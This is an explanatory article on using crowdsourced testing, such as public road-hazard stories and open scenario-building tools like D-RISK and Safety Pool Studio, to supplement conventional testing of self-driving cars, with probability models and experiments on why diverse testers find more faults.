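# Crowdsourced testing as a supplement to conventional testing of safety-critical software and autonomous systems

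## What are crowdsourced testing and conventional safety testing?

In crowdsourced testing, people from outside the development team, recruited through an open call, do part of the testing. It developed as a commercial service for consumer software, and some projects now use it for systems that can kill people when they fail, such as self-driving cars. In these projects it supplements conventional safety testing, in which a developer or contracted laboratory plans and carries out reviews, simulations, test-track runs and supervised road trials.

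In one such project, D-RISK in the UK, a driver described going up a hill when an oncoming car lost a wheel, which rolled down towards the driver and gathered speed. The story appears on DG Cities' *D-RISK* page, which does not say whether it was ever simulated. *Safe and sound* (2021), from the simulation company Claytex, explains how the project turns stories into simulations. Project staff compare each new story with a library of earlier ones and keep it if it is unique. Claytex then rebuilds the vehicles' movements in software and adds models of the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), so that the driving software receives signals like those from a real road. The simulation tests whether the driving software can avoid the hazard.

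### Terms

The *crowd* is everyone outside the development team who joins a test through an open call, whether paid or unpaid. Sarı, Tosun and Işıklar Alptekin (2019), in *A systematic literature review on crowdsourcing in software engineering*, also treat the open call as the defining feature, and most of the studies they reviewed concern coding and testing. The crowd includes a motorist who answers a Facebook advert about near misses, but not a safety driver on the carmaker's payroll.

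A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as a car's brakes. An *autonomous system* chooses its own actions in situations that its designers cannot fully list in advance. A car that decides when to pull out round a parked van is autonomous, but cruise control that holds a set speed is not. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly excludes "automatic systems without complex rules". It also lists a basic difficulty for testers, that nobody knows how a black-box component (one whose inner workings they cannot follow) will perform in a scenario they have not run.

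The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system should work, such as road types, speeds and weather. For a car designed to drive itself only on motorways, the wheel on the hill is out of scope, so testers should check whether the self-driving system stays off there.

A *scenario* is a description of a sequence of events that the system must handle, with its setting and the other actors. Menzel and colleagues' *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) separated three levels of detail, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still starts from them. For the wheel they might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

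- Functional scenario, in words: an oncoming car loses a wheel on a hill, and the wheel rolls towards the test vehicle.
- Logical scenario, with ranges: gradient 4–12%, test vehicle at 20–60 km/h, wheel 30–80 m ahead when it comes loose.
- Concrete scenario, with one value for each parameter: 8%, 40 km/h, 50 m.

With steps of one percentage point, 5 km/h and 10 m, these three ranges yield 9 × 9 × 6 = 486 concrete scenarios. Adding four kinds of weather and five paths for the wheel would raise that to 9,720, and continuous ranges would make the number infinite. A member of the public will usually describe a scenario only at the functional level, since few drivers who remember a wheel coming at them could give the gradient. Engineers therefore have to choose the ranges, and a poor choice can leave out the dangerous values.

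Only a concrete scenario can be run. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls it a test case once it has pass/fail criteria. The *test oracle* is the rule or person that decides whether the system passed. The obvious rule is "no collision", but it is weak. A practitioner told Liao, Zhang and colleagues (*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, 2025) that a system can keep its collision rate low in tests by braking hard and often, which may get it hit from behind on a real road.

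An *edge case* is a rare situation that the system may handle badly. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is unexpected. *Exposure* is how often a situation occurs in real use. Cars encounter parked vans constantly but hardly ever encounter loose wheels. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of situations, requirements or code that the tests have exercised. A team that has run 300 of the 486 wheel scenarios has covered 62% of them, but this figure gives no information about situations outside the set.

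A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car can drive itself on motorways in daylight. A supporting claim might be that the car avoids debris, with simulator and track results as evidence. The UN rules for driverless cars are based on safety cases. Governments adopted these rules in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

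### The conventional campaign

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The experts said their test plans vary with the function under test, the operational design domain and the system's maturity, and that engineers often return to an earlier stage when the software changes. Still, the same stages recur. An older study, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), gives a rough idea of how common each stage was. Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at ten companies for that study, then surveyed 100 people who had worked on such systems.

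Testing starts with unit tests, which check one component at a time. In the survey, 52% of respondents ran them. A unit test for ordinary code gives a function an input and compares the output with the expected result. To test a neural network that recognises objects, developers cut short clips from recorded driving, label them, and check the network's output against the labels.

Simulation comes next, and 87% used it. The driving software controls a virtual car, so a collision does no damage, and engineers can replay old recordings after every change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. But a pure software simulation can't expose a failing sensor or a slow data link, so several of the experts Song and colleagues interviewed connect real hardware, and later a whole vehicle, to the simulated world.

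The next stage tests the car in motion. On a proving ground (a closed test track), a team stages scenarios with real vehicles and dummies. Two of Lou's interviewees said that setting up a scenario often took between two weeks and a month. On public roads, staff ride along and record data, and a common measure is the distance the car covers before a human has to take over. One interviewee said the road stage covers 50,000 to 100,000 km, and only 8% of the survey participants had gone beyond 100,000 km.

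To decide when testing was sufficient, the experts in the 2026 interviews used requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and certification results. Where those gave no clear answer, two of them relied on engineering experience. None reported an established way to tell when the set of scenarios is complete.

The problems a testing campaign can find depend heavily on where its scenarios come from. In a survey by Lou and colleagues, 80% took scenarios from common road scenes, 57% from driving experience, 54% from public benchmarks (shared collections of recorded driving), 40% from traffic law and 23% from accident reports. These figures are dated and rough. More than half of the respondents worked at research institutes, and the percentages probably describe only those who had tested in the real world, a little under 60 people.

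The newer survey by Liao and colleagues, also with 100 respondents, asked about methods instead of sources, so the two surveys can't show a trend. Among those who tested whole systems made of separate modules, 72% used knowledge-based methods, in which experts write scenarios from what they know. Others started from recorded traffic or used an algorithm to vary the parameters in search of a failure. The nine experts in 2026 gave a similar list: standards and regulations, expert knowledge, real-world data and synthetic scenarios. None of these lists includes the public as a separate source. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six ways of obtaining scenarios, but the public isn't among them either, and the only people who write scenarios are experts.

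### Situations that nobody on the team thought of

One of Lou's interviewees recalled road tests on Californian highways in which the system struggled to detect lane lines under the setting sun, which the team had not expected when it designed its scenarios. Crowdsourced testing might help find such unexpected cases. In the same survey, 63% rated finding them as important or very important, and the usual way to find them seemed to be to drive more. But to verify that a system fails catastrophically no more than once in 10 million hours, a developer needs at least 10 million hours of testing, or about 1,141 years for a single vehicle driving day and night.

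Of the answers Liao and colleagues received to their follow-up questions, 59% still mentioned too little diversity in rare cases. One respondent's example was driving fast at night in heavy fog when a black animal suddenly crosses the road. Engineers can add a case like this to their test list once someone has named it. A danger that nobody has listed is a harder problem, because a team can cover 100% of its list without ever encountering it.

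There is some evidence that missing scenarios are not carmakers' main worry about testing. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners at one large carmaker rated twelve open questions about testing on a five-point scale. How to cover the long tail (the many situations that are each very rare) tied for last, at 2.80. How to test systems in which one neural network handles everything from sensors to steering tied for first, at 4.40. With only five raters, this evidence is weak.

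Asking the public can help because millions of road users have seen far more odd events, in more places, than any test team. A near miss also leaves no accident report, as D-RISK points out, so the people who were there may be the only source. The public can also describe combinations of hazards that an engineer might have considered only separately. For example, Autocar's *Under the skin* retells the story of a driver who swerved round a cow and then nearly hit a table in the fast lane. DG Cities' *Introducing Project D-RISK* asserts that rare cases together make up most of the risk in autonomous driving, but gives no measurement to support this.

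One doubt about crowdsourced testing is that developers already draw on driving experience, so the crowd may only add more of the same kind of knowledge. A second, seemingly more serious doubt is that people report what surprised them, while a machine can fail in situations that no human would find worth mentioning, such as driving into a low sun. A large collection of true reports about strange events could therefore still be badly matched to the weaknesses of a particular system.

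### Five things a crowd can do

Telling stories is only one way for outsiders to take part.

- They can report experiences, as the driver with the wheel did.
- They can act inside a test, for example by steering another car or a pedestrian in a shared simulator and trying to catch the driving software out.
- They can search the software itself for faults, as independent security researchers do when a carmaker offers a reward for flaws in its code.
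- They can judge behaviour, which makes them part of the test oracle. D-RISK showed people clips of simulated driving and had them rate how safe it looked, without telling them whether the response was a human's or a machine's.
- They can use the product in the field. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, which began in 2020, let experienced drivers try the newest version of its software on the road.

These jobs produce different kinds of evidence. Reports provide scenarios but don't evaluate any system. Judges assess scenarios that someone else chose. Field use tests the actual product in real operating conditions, but it puts bystanders at risk who didn't volunteer.

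### Crowdtesting of apps

Commercial crowdsourced testing dates from 2007. Harvard D3's *Applause* reports that Doron Reuveni and Roy Solomon saw that companies had to build apps for hundreds of devices in thousands of places, but mostly tested them in-house. They contacted 100 testers around the world within three weeks and started uTest, which now trades as Applause. They pitched the service partly on cost. Reuveni told ISRAEL21c that $12,000 a year was a fifth of what an in-house tester in Israel would cost. uTest signed up 50 customers in less than a year, and Applause now says its community has more than 1.7 million people. These figures show that companies will pay for the service, but they don't measure how many faults a crowd finds that an in-house team would have missed.

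Several of the reasons crowdsourced testing may work very well for apps do not apply to safety-critical systems. App testers already own phones, and customers pay for the variety of those devices. Few people outside a carmaker have a prototype car, so most outsiders have to test indirectly, through stories or simulators. App faults also tend to be obvious, such as a frozen screen, whereas judging whether a car braked early enough takes instruments and an agreed rule. If an app crashes during a test, the tester can restart it, but a car crash can injure people.

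The two kinds of testing also have different purposes. An app company wants a list of faults to fix, and a longer list is a better result. Someone writing a safety case has to argue about the faults that remain, and a hundred reports from the public do not show how many there are.

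## Why might many outsiders find failures that a test team misses?

Outsiders are useful to a test team if they notice faults that the team tends to overlook. A simple probability model shows how much they can add, and why hiring more people like the existing testers often adds less.

### The detection model

Suppose each tester finds fault i with probability pᵢ. If n testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing over all faults gives the number of different faults the group finds on average:

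Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If the testers differ, the chance that everyone misses a fault is the product of their individual chances of missing it.

In an invented example, a system has two faults, A and B. A team member finds A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.01. An outsider is worse at finding A (0.2) but better at finding B (0.1). On their own, the team member is the better tester, finding 0.51 faults on average against the outsider's 0.30.

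| Group | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 team members | 0.999 | 0.096 | 1.09 |
| 20 team members | 1.000 | 0.182 | 1.18 |
| 5 team members and 5 outsiders | 0.990 | 0.438 | 1.43 |
| 10 outsiders | 0.893 | 0.651 | 1.54 |

Ten team members are almost certain to find A, so most of them only repeat each other's work. Replacing five of them with outsiders lowers the chance of finding A by about one percentage point but raises the chance of finding B from 10% to 44%. A group made up only of team members would need 56 people to match the mixed group of ten. The outsiders also need to be good at finding faults that the team tends to miss. If they found B with probability 0.005 instead of 0.1, the mixed group would find 1.06 faults on average, slightly fewer than the team alone.

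The advantage of mixing depends on how much testing the team has already done. With two testers, a pair of team members finds 0.77 faults on average and a mixed pair finds 0.71. With four, the mixed group finds more, 1.05 against 0.98, because by then the team members have probably found A. This is a reason to use a crowd as a supplement to the team.

Ten outsiders with no team members have the highest average in the table, but they miss fault A about 11% of the time. They would be a poor choice if A were a brake failure and B a misplaced icon. A comparison for a safety-critical system should therefore weight each fault by the harm it can do.

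### An experiment with 130 testers

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, measured how the number of defects found grows as testers are added. In their study, 130 students on a software testing course at Aalto University in Finland tested the text editor jEdit through its normal user interface. The researchers had planted 24 defects in the features they used for the comparison, and the program also contained real ones.

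In the first year, 79 students had two hours to test these features in a supervised classroom. In the second year, 51 other students tested the same features on their own for as long as they liked, averaging about 9.9 hours. Students worked alone in both years. The researchers then put the students in 10,000 random orders and counted how many different defects the first two, three or more students in each order had found between them.

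A student with two hours found 7.58 defects on average, and a student without a time limit found 11.28. Two time-limited students together found 12.07 in a total of four hours, at least as many as one unrestricted student found, in less than half the time. Five time-limited students found 19.32 in a total of ten hours, 71% more than one unrestricted student found in about the same time. Pairs were also more consistent. When the top and bottom 5% of results are excluded, a time-limited pair found between 8 and 17 defects, and a single unrestricted student found between 4 and 18.

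Some defects were evidently much harder to find than others. Two time-limited students would have found 15.16 defects between them if they had never found the same one, but they shared about three. The published percentages imply about 54 known defects in these features. If all 54 had been equally easy to find, two students would have shared about one on average, and 40 students would have found nearly all of them. Instead, 40 students found 41, and one more student would have added only 0.3.

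More testers also meant more useless reports. Depending on the test condition, the tenth tester added 1.0–1.2 new defects on average, but also 1.4–4.4 invalid reports and 4.6–10.1 duplicates. A report was invalid if the defect didn't exist or nobody could understand the description. To find the best group size, Mäntylä and Itkonen used the F-score, which combines the share of all defects that a group found with the share of its findings that were valid. For the time-limited students, the F-score peaked at 17 testers when duplicates weren't penalized, but at five when they were penalized as much as invalid reports. The best crowd size therefore depends partly on how easily a project can filter out duplicates.

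The experiment can't show why the time-limited groups did better. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest four reasons:

- Different people find different defects.
- A deadline makes people work faster.
- After hours with the same features, testers stop noticing what is wrong with them.
- Students without a limit may not have known when to stop.

The number of people, the deadline and the supervision changed together, so the data can't separate these explanations. The second-year students also reported their own hours, most participants had little testing experience, and the defect counts didn't reflect severity.

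The experiment supports using several testers instead of one, but does not show that outsiders find failures that a test team misses. All the participants came from the same course, none of them answered an open call, and the researchers did not compare them with a professional team.

An earlier experiment by Wood and colleagues, which Mäntylä and Itkonen summarise, suggests that a second tester can help without being very different from the first. One tester found 56.5% of the defects on average, two using the same technique found 72.1%, and two using different techniques found 74.8%, so most of the gain came from adding a second person. This fits the model, in which similar testers are still useful while fairly easy faults remain.

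### Why people miss the same faults

The model assumes that testers are independent, meaning that one tester missing a fault doesn't make the next more likely to miss it. The best-known test of a similar assumption comes from N-version programming, in which separate programmers write versions of the same program and the computer uses the answer most versions give. This should be highly reliable if the versions rarely fail together. The method was expensive and mostly interested developers of safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write them cheaply.

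For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

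The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have been expected in only about 127 cases, roughly a tenth as many.

Different programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Three points form a straight line when the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities. The programmers also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

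This is only indirect evidence about testers, because writing a program is a different task from testing one, but someone who never thinks of the 180° case while programming probably won't think to test it either. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

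Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model of why separate work can still lead to joint failures. Applied to testers, it starts from the chance θ that a randomly chosen tester misses a given fault. This chance is higher for some faults than for others. Two testers both miss the fault with probability θ², and averaging over all faults gives:

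mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance can't be negative, so joint misses are at least as common as the average miss rate implies. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half of the faults and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other half. The average is 50%, which implies a 25% chance that two testers both miss a fault, but the true figure is 41%. For five testers, the average implies 3%, but the true figure is 30%, because nearly all the joint misses are among the hard faults. The formula at the start of this section avoids this error as long as each fault has its own pᵢ.

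Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that programmers develop with different methods. For testers, this means two groups, each with its own θ for every fault. The chance that one person from each group misses the same fault is the product of the two averages plus the covariance, which is positive if the groups tend to miss the same faults and negative if they tend to miss different ones. If the second group finds the first group's hard faults easy and its easy ones hard, both members of a mixed pair miss only 9% of faults, compared with 25% if their misses were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar conclusion for "forced diversity", in which someone deliberately makes the designs differ instead of relying on separate teams to produce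 different ones.

It is hard to know whether the covariance is negative in a real project. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. It would therefore be unsafe to estimate the remaining risk by multiplying several groups' small chances of missing a fault.

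A crowd can also miss failures because everyone in it uses the same interface. If a driving simulator doesn't show glare from a low sun, no participant can discover that glare hides the lane lines from the car's camera, however many people take part. Similarly, if a web form only has questions about collisions, most near misses will go unreported.

A shared culture is a less absolute limit, but it can make people likely to notice or miss the same failures. Drivers tend to report what seems strange to them, which depends on the roads they know. Where cattle often wander onto the road, a driver may not think a cow is worth reporting, even though a car developed elsewhere may handle it badly. Suppose everyone in one of ten regions would notice a certain hazard, and no one in the other nine would. Five people from five different regions, chosen at random, would find it 50% of the time, but five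 people from one randomly chosen region would find it only 10% of the time, even though each person's average chance is 10% in both cases.

These effects of interface and culture are inferred from the model, not measured. Knight and Leveson come closest to measuring them. They found that distance alone didn't prevent shared mistakes, which suggests that recruiting testers from distant places may not be enough. Some blind spots may also be common to people in general. In a study of code review that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, people spotted superfluous statements over five times as often as missing ones. Recruiting from more countries might not help much with finding such omissions.

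### Can diverse groups beat able ones?

Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that hiring the best individual testers to avoid these problems can backfire, because the best performers tend to be alike. Their paper contains a computer simulation and a theorem.

In the simulation, 2,000 positions on a ring each have a random value between 0 and 100, and problem solvers look for high values. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers had many step lengths in common, so they got stuck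 in the same places.

The theorem assumes that there is a single best solution, that no solver always finds it, that no solver ever makes a solution worse, and that for every other solution, at least one solver can move on from it. Its conclusion is that, for some group sizes, a random group will beat a group of the best individuals.

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. In her counterexample, four solutions have the values 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best solver gets stuck at both solutions with value 2, and the other two solvers only move between them. Some solver can always move on, as the theorem requires, but the group never reaches the solution with value 3, and the whole group does no better than its best member. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem.

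Thompson's more damaging objection is that the repaired theorem is nearly trivial, because it allows unlimited copies of each solver. Suppose there are six solvers, each of which can be drawn repeatedly. A group of 50 drawn at random almost certainly includes all six, while the best 50 from 10,000 random draws are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. Under the theorem's assumptions, 50 copies do no better than one, so the theorem compares the best solver alone with a group that contains the best solver and all the others. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, proves the main point without copies or probability, and shows that under the same assumptions a large enough random group always agrees on the perfect solution, unlike real groups.

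The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and Grim, Singer and colleagues reproduced it in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. Their random groups beat groups of the best performers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But performance on one random ring hardly predicted performance on another (the correlation was 0.16), so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring values more alike, skill carried over from one ring to the next, and once the values were smooth enough, the groups of best performers won. With a larger choice of step lengths, the random groups moved ahead again. When all members searched at the same time instead of taking turns, groups that mixed the two kinds of solver did better than groups of either kind alone.

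Thompson also argued that the random groups won because of randomness, not diversity, since groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* disputes this and calls for clearer measures of diversity. The main problem seems to be Hong and Page's measure, which compares two solvers position by position, so solvers with the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different although they use the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that repeated as few step lengths as possible, and these beat random groups.

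The dispute leaves little support for a general law that diversity beats ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* likewise concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The case for crowdsourced testing doesn't depend on such a law. Unlike the solvers in those models, who look for one best answer, testers are collecting many faults, and a fault still counts if only one of them finds it.

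### Recruiting people with different blind spots

Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in age or ethnicity, from functional diversity, which is differences in how people see and approach a problem. Recruiters can easily check identity diversity, but only functional diversity changes the probabilities in the detection model. For example, a panel perfectly balanced by age may still consist entirely of people who commute by car in the same city.

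A project could identify situations its own testers rarely experience and recruit people who experience them often. For a self-driving car, these people might be motorcyclists, wheelchair users, night-shift workers or drivers from places with long winters. The project should use several recruitment channels, because a single advert may mostly reach similar people. It can also create differences, as in forced diversity, by giving participants different tasks, weather conditions or viewpoints in a simulator.

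Outsiders still need enough skill to recognise a fault. In usability studies that Mäntylä and Itkonen review, a novice found 22% of a banking system's problems on average, while an expert in both usability and that type of system found 59.5%. Using several novices can make up for some of this difference, but they will still miss faults that none of them would recognise.

It is less clear whether participants should see each other's reports. Mäntylä and Itkonen note that coordination might avoid repeated work but might also make people think alike, and they leave the question to future research. A cautious project could collect each person's first report before showing them anyone else's.

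The project can test whether its recruits differ before it pays for thousands. It could give a small sample from each recruitment channel a system with known faults, including some that its own team missed, and record which faults each person finds. If the people from one channel find only what the team already found, recruiting more of them is like going from ten team members to twenty in the example above.

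## How are the public's road experiences turned into tests?

To turn someone's memory of a strange event on the road into a test for a self-driving car, somebody has to collect the story, write it as a scenario, choose the speeds and distances, and decide what counts as a pass. In the British project D-RISK, staff turned the public's stories into scenarios. Safety Pool Studio, a website from the University of Warwick, lets members of the public lay out the scenario themselves.

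### How D-RISK collected stories

D-RISK won its funding in a government competition for simulation projects that opened in January 2018. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Collaborative R&D Competition Results* puts the grant at £3m and the value of the whole project at £3.8m, although D-RISK's own report calls it a £3m project. The original partners were aiPod (a US start-up that led the project), Claytex, the consultancy DG Cities, Imperial College London and Transport for London. Later lists have the London company dRISK.ai in place of aiPod, and some omit Transport for London. Work began in November 2019 and was due to finish in March 2022.

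The partners also took cases from traffic cameras, dashcams and accident reports. DG Cities wanted "you'll never believe what I once saw" stories from the public, not the hazards that drivers meet every week. On the opening page of its *D-Risk Edge Case Survey*, it told people to look for events that could cause an accident, were unpredictable or complex, and happened rarely or only once. The form took about five minutes, and only adults could fill it in.

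The main survey ran online from December 2020 to February 2021 and produced 1,034 usable responses. Much of it was about attitudes to self-driving cars, and it included the blind video ratings. D-RISK then asked four questions about any edge case the respondent had experienced:

- What was the situation, including the road users involved and the weather?
- What did you do?
- What did others do?
- What was the outcome?

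Participants supplied 411 edge cases, about 30% of which were near misses. Accident reports leave out near misses, so these cases are the best evidence that the survey added something. However, cameras also record near misses, and D-RISK was already using camera footage.

The project kept only unique cases, so the number of the 411 that were new to the library would be more useful, but D-RISK's report doesn't include it. In September 2021, Ed Houghton of DG Cities told the magazine that interviewed Claytex that the team had captured 300 real-life scenarios. It isn't clear whether that was an earlier total or the number left after removing duplicates. D-RISK also didn't compare the stories with a carmaker's own list of scenarios, so nobody knows how many would have been new to a conventional testing campaign.

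DG Cities later took the search to Coventry, York, Wrexham, Leeds, Norwich and Edinburgh. As it recounts in *Excuse me, do you have a moment to tell us*, it chose places that trials of self-driving cars often leave out, and set up stands in museums, markets, universities and office lobbies. The stands were in cities because more people pass by there, but many people who stopped lived in the countryside. They talked about pheasants, deer and owls on the road, farm vehicles, hunting parties and narrow lanes with passing places. DG Cities considered many of the cases previously uncaptured, but did not say how many it collected or how it checked that they were new.

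dRISK.ai then added the stories to its *knowledge graph*, a database that links related events, alongside the cases from cameras and accident reports. The company can export a case in standard file formats to several simulators, as its chief technology officer explains in Goldbeck's *Training and Testing Autonomous Vehicles on Edge Case Scenarios*. Chess Stetson, the company's chief executive, argued in the magazine feature that a car should face different situations in every test, and ones it hasn't seen before. A developer can tune its software to any fixed set of tests, which is a good reason to keep collecting cases.

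### From a wheelchair story to a pass or fail

One story on DG Cities' project page is about a man in an electric wheelchair who "suddenly pulled out onto the road without warning". The published story contains no other details. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from D-RISK.

The story might become a functional scenario in which a car is driving along a street in a town when a person in an electric wheelchair leaves the pavement and crosses its lane. The town and the pavement are guesses, because neither is in the story, and the next two levels require many more guesses.

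| Detail | In the story | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road user | Man in an electric wheelchair | The same | The same |
| Car's speed | Missing | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Wheelchair's speed | Missing | 3–8 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Car's distance from the wheelchair's path when the wheelchair leaves the kerb | Missing | 10–40 m | 25 m |
| Driver's view | Missing | Clear, or blocked by a parked van | Clear |
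| Road surface | Missing | Dry or wet | Dry |

In the concrete scenario, the car is travelling at 11.1 m/s and would reach the wheelchair's path in 2.25 seconds. By then the wheelchair will be 2.5 m into the road, so a car that doesn't change speed or direction will hit it. A reasonable pass criterion is that the car never comes within 1 m of the wheelchair and never crosses the centre line.

Whether the car can meet this criterion by braking depends on its stopping distance:

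stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes, and a is how hard it brakes. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs 14.4 m to stop and passes the test easily. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it needs 25.5 m and hits the wheelchair at about 9 km/h. The car can pass with a delay of up to about 1.4 seconds.

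The same criterion makes less sense at the edge of the logical ranges. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the wheelchair comes out at 8 km/h, only 10 m ahead. Braking alone takes 13.8 m at that speed, so even a car with no delay can't stop in time, and one with a delay of 0.5 seconds hits the wheelchair at about 44 km/h. An engineer could drop the case as impossible, or start the test a few seconds earlier to check whether the car slows down for a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb, as a careful driver might. The driver who told the story never mentioned whether the man was visible beforehand, so it's unclear whether the earlier start is fairer.

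The engineer also has to decide when the wheelchair sets off. If it always starts ten seconds into the simulation, a car that drives a little slower than expected will still be far away, and the danger disappears. Starting the wheelchair when the car is 25 m from the wheelchair's path works better. A slower car then still meets the wheelchair, but its lower speed makes a collision easier to avoid.

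If the test is to cover recognition as well as braking, the simulated wheelchair must also produce realistic camera and radar data. D-RISK's partners evidently think this work is unfinished. Their next project, DeepSafe, starts from the view that current artificial data isn't realistic enough for training, according to a summary published by Zenzic.

### Letting the public build the scenario

Safety Pool Studio lets people do part of the work of turning their own road experiences into tests. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, launched it in autumn 2024, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Open online platform for public to influence AV development* (2024). People build a road from tiles, each showing one segment, then add road users and give them behaviours. They can work in their own language and play the result immediately, according to the university's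 *World's first open online platform gives public a voice in safety*. They can also submit events they have not experienced but expect or fear, including their worries about self-driving cars.

Few motorists will manage to turn their experiences into tests without a simple editor, since even professionals find it hard. Lou and colleagues reported that even a simple scenario, in which one car cuts into another's lane, took 258 lines in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing traffic events. In their survey, 65% of respondents found the tools that came with simulators cumbersome. One developer had gathered accident videos from the internet but found it hard to turn them into tests automatically.

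Simulators for engineers cannot run a tile layout. *Translating Crowdsourced Scenarios for use in Simulation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dodoiu et al., 2025) describes a pipeline that converts the layout into an OpenDRIVE file, which contains the road, and an OpenSCENARIO file, which contains the events. According to *Txt2Sce* (2025), a paper on generating scenarios from written reports, the main parts of an OpenSCENARIO file include the road users, a link to the road file, and a *storyboard* of actions and the conditions that start them.

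Dodoiu and colleagues try to preserve what the user meant by keeping the events in order. Suppose someone builds a scene in which a van stops, a wheelchair user comes out from behind it, and a cyclist then swerves. The storyboard can start each event only after the previous one, so the cyclist swerves only after the wheelchair user has appeared, whatever the car under test does.

Keeping the events in order doesn't determine their timing, though. The cyclist might swerve half a second or three seconds after the wheelchair appears, and the danger may depend entirely on that delay. The simulator also needs exact positions, lane widths, speeds and accelerations. Dodoiu and colleagues call the public's scenarios "highly abstract", and the pipeline or an engineer has to supply the missing values. Every value in the finished file is precise, so a later reader could easily mistake an invented speed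 for an observed one. It would help if each file recorded which values came from the user.

This kind of translation predates the Studio. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) presents a tool that converted scenarios made of keywords into the same two formats, but experts had prepared the keywords. Safety Pool's *Notes on Auto-Translations from WMG's SDL Level-2 to ASAM OpenX scenario formats* calls the conversion from Warwick's own scenario language "non-trivial" because the languages have different structures and the translation has to be based on meaning.

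There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used the Studio. Warwick also hasn't reported how many of the public's scenarios developers have run, or whether any scenario made a car fail. So far, the Studio shows that the public can be given a usable tool, which is a much weaker result than finding a fault.

### The Safety Pool database

The Studio is named after the Safety Pool Scenario Database, which WMG and the company Deepen AI launched in March 2021. Since September 2022, organisations have been able to earn access to more of the database by sharing their own scenarios. WMG's head of verification and validation, Siddartha Khastgir, explained the system in an interview, James (2023), *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*. Every member can use the public section. When an organisation contributes scenarios, Safety Pool scores them for uniqueness and validity and awards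 credits, which the organisation can exchange for scenarios in a restricted section. Organisations can't buy credits.

This gives competing companies a reason to share dangerous situations they would otherwise keep to themselves. Scoring for uniqueness should also discourage the duplicates that filled the reports in Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment. But a scenario can be unique because it is very unlikely, so a high score isn't evidence that the scenario matters on real roads. Warwick's descriptions of the Studio mention no credits for individuals, who apparently contribute out of interest or concern.

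The database is large, but most of its scenarios can't have come from the Studio's users. The interview, which came out before the Studio did, already gave a figure of more than 250,000 scenarios, and the University of Warwick's *Facilities and Equipment* page now gives more than 270,000. Khastgir named two sources of scenarios: data such as accident records, insurance claims and recorded driving, and analysis of how a system's design could make it fail. The interview also gave a figure of more than 500 organisations, whereas the Warwick page gives "over 150 organisations" without explaining the lower number. The page also mentions plans for UK regulators to use the database.

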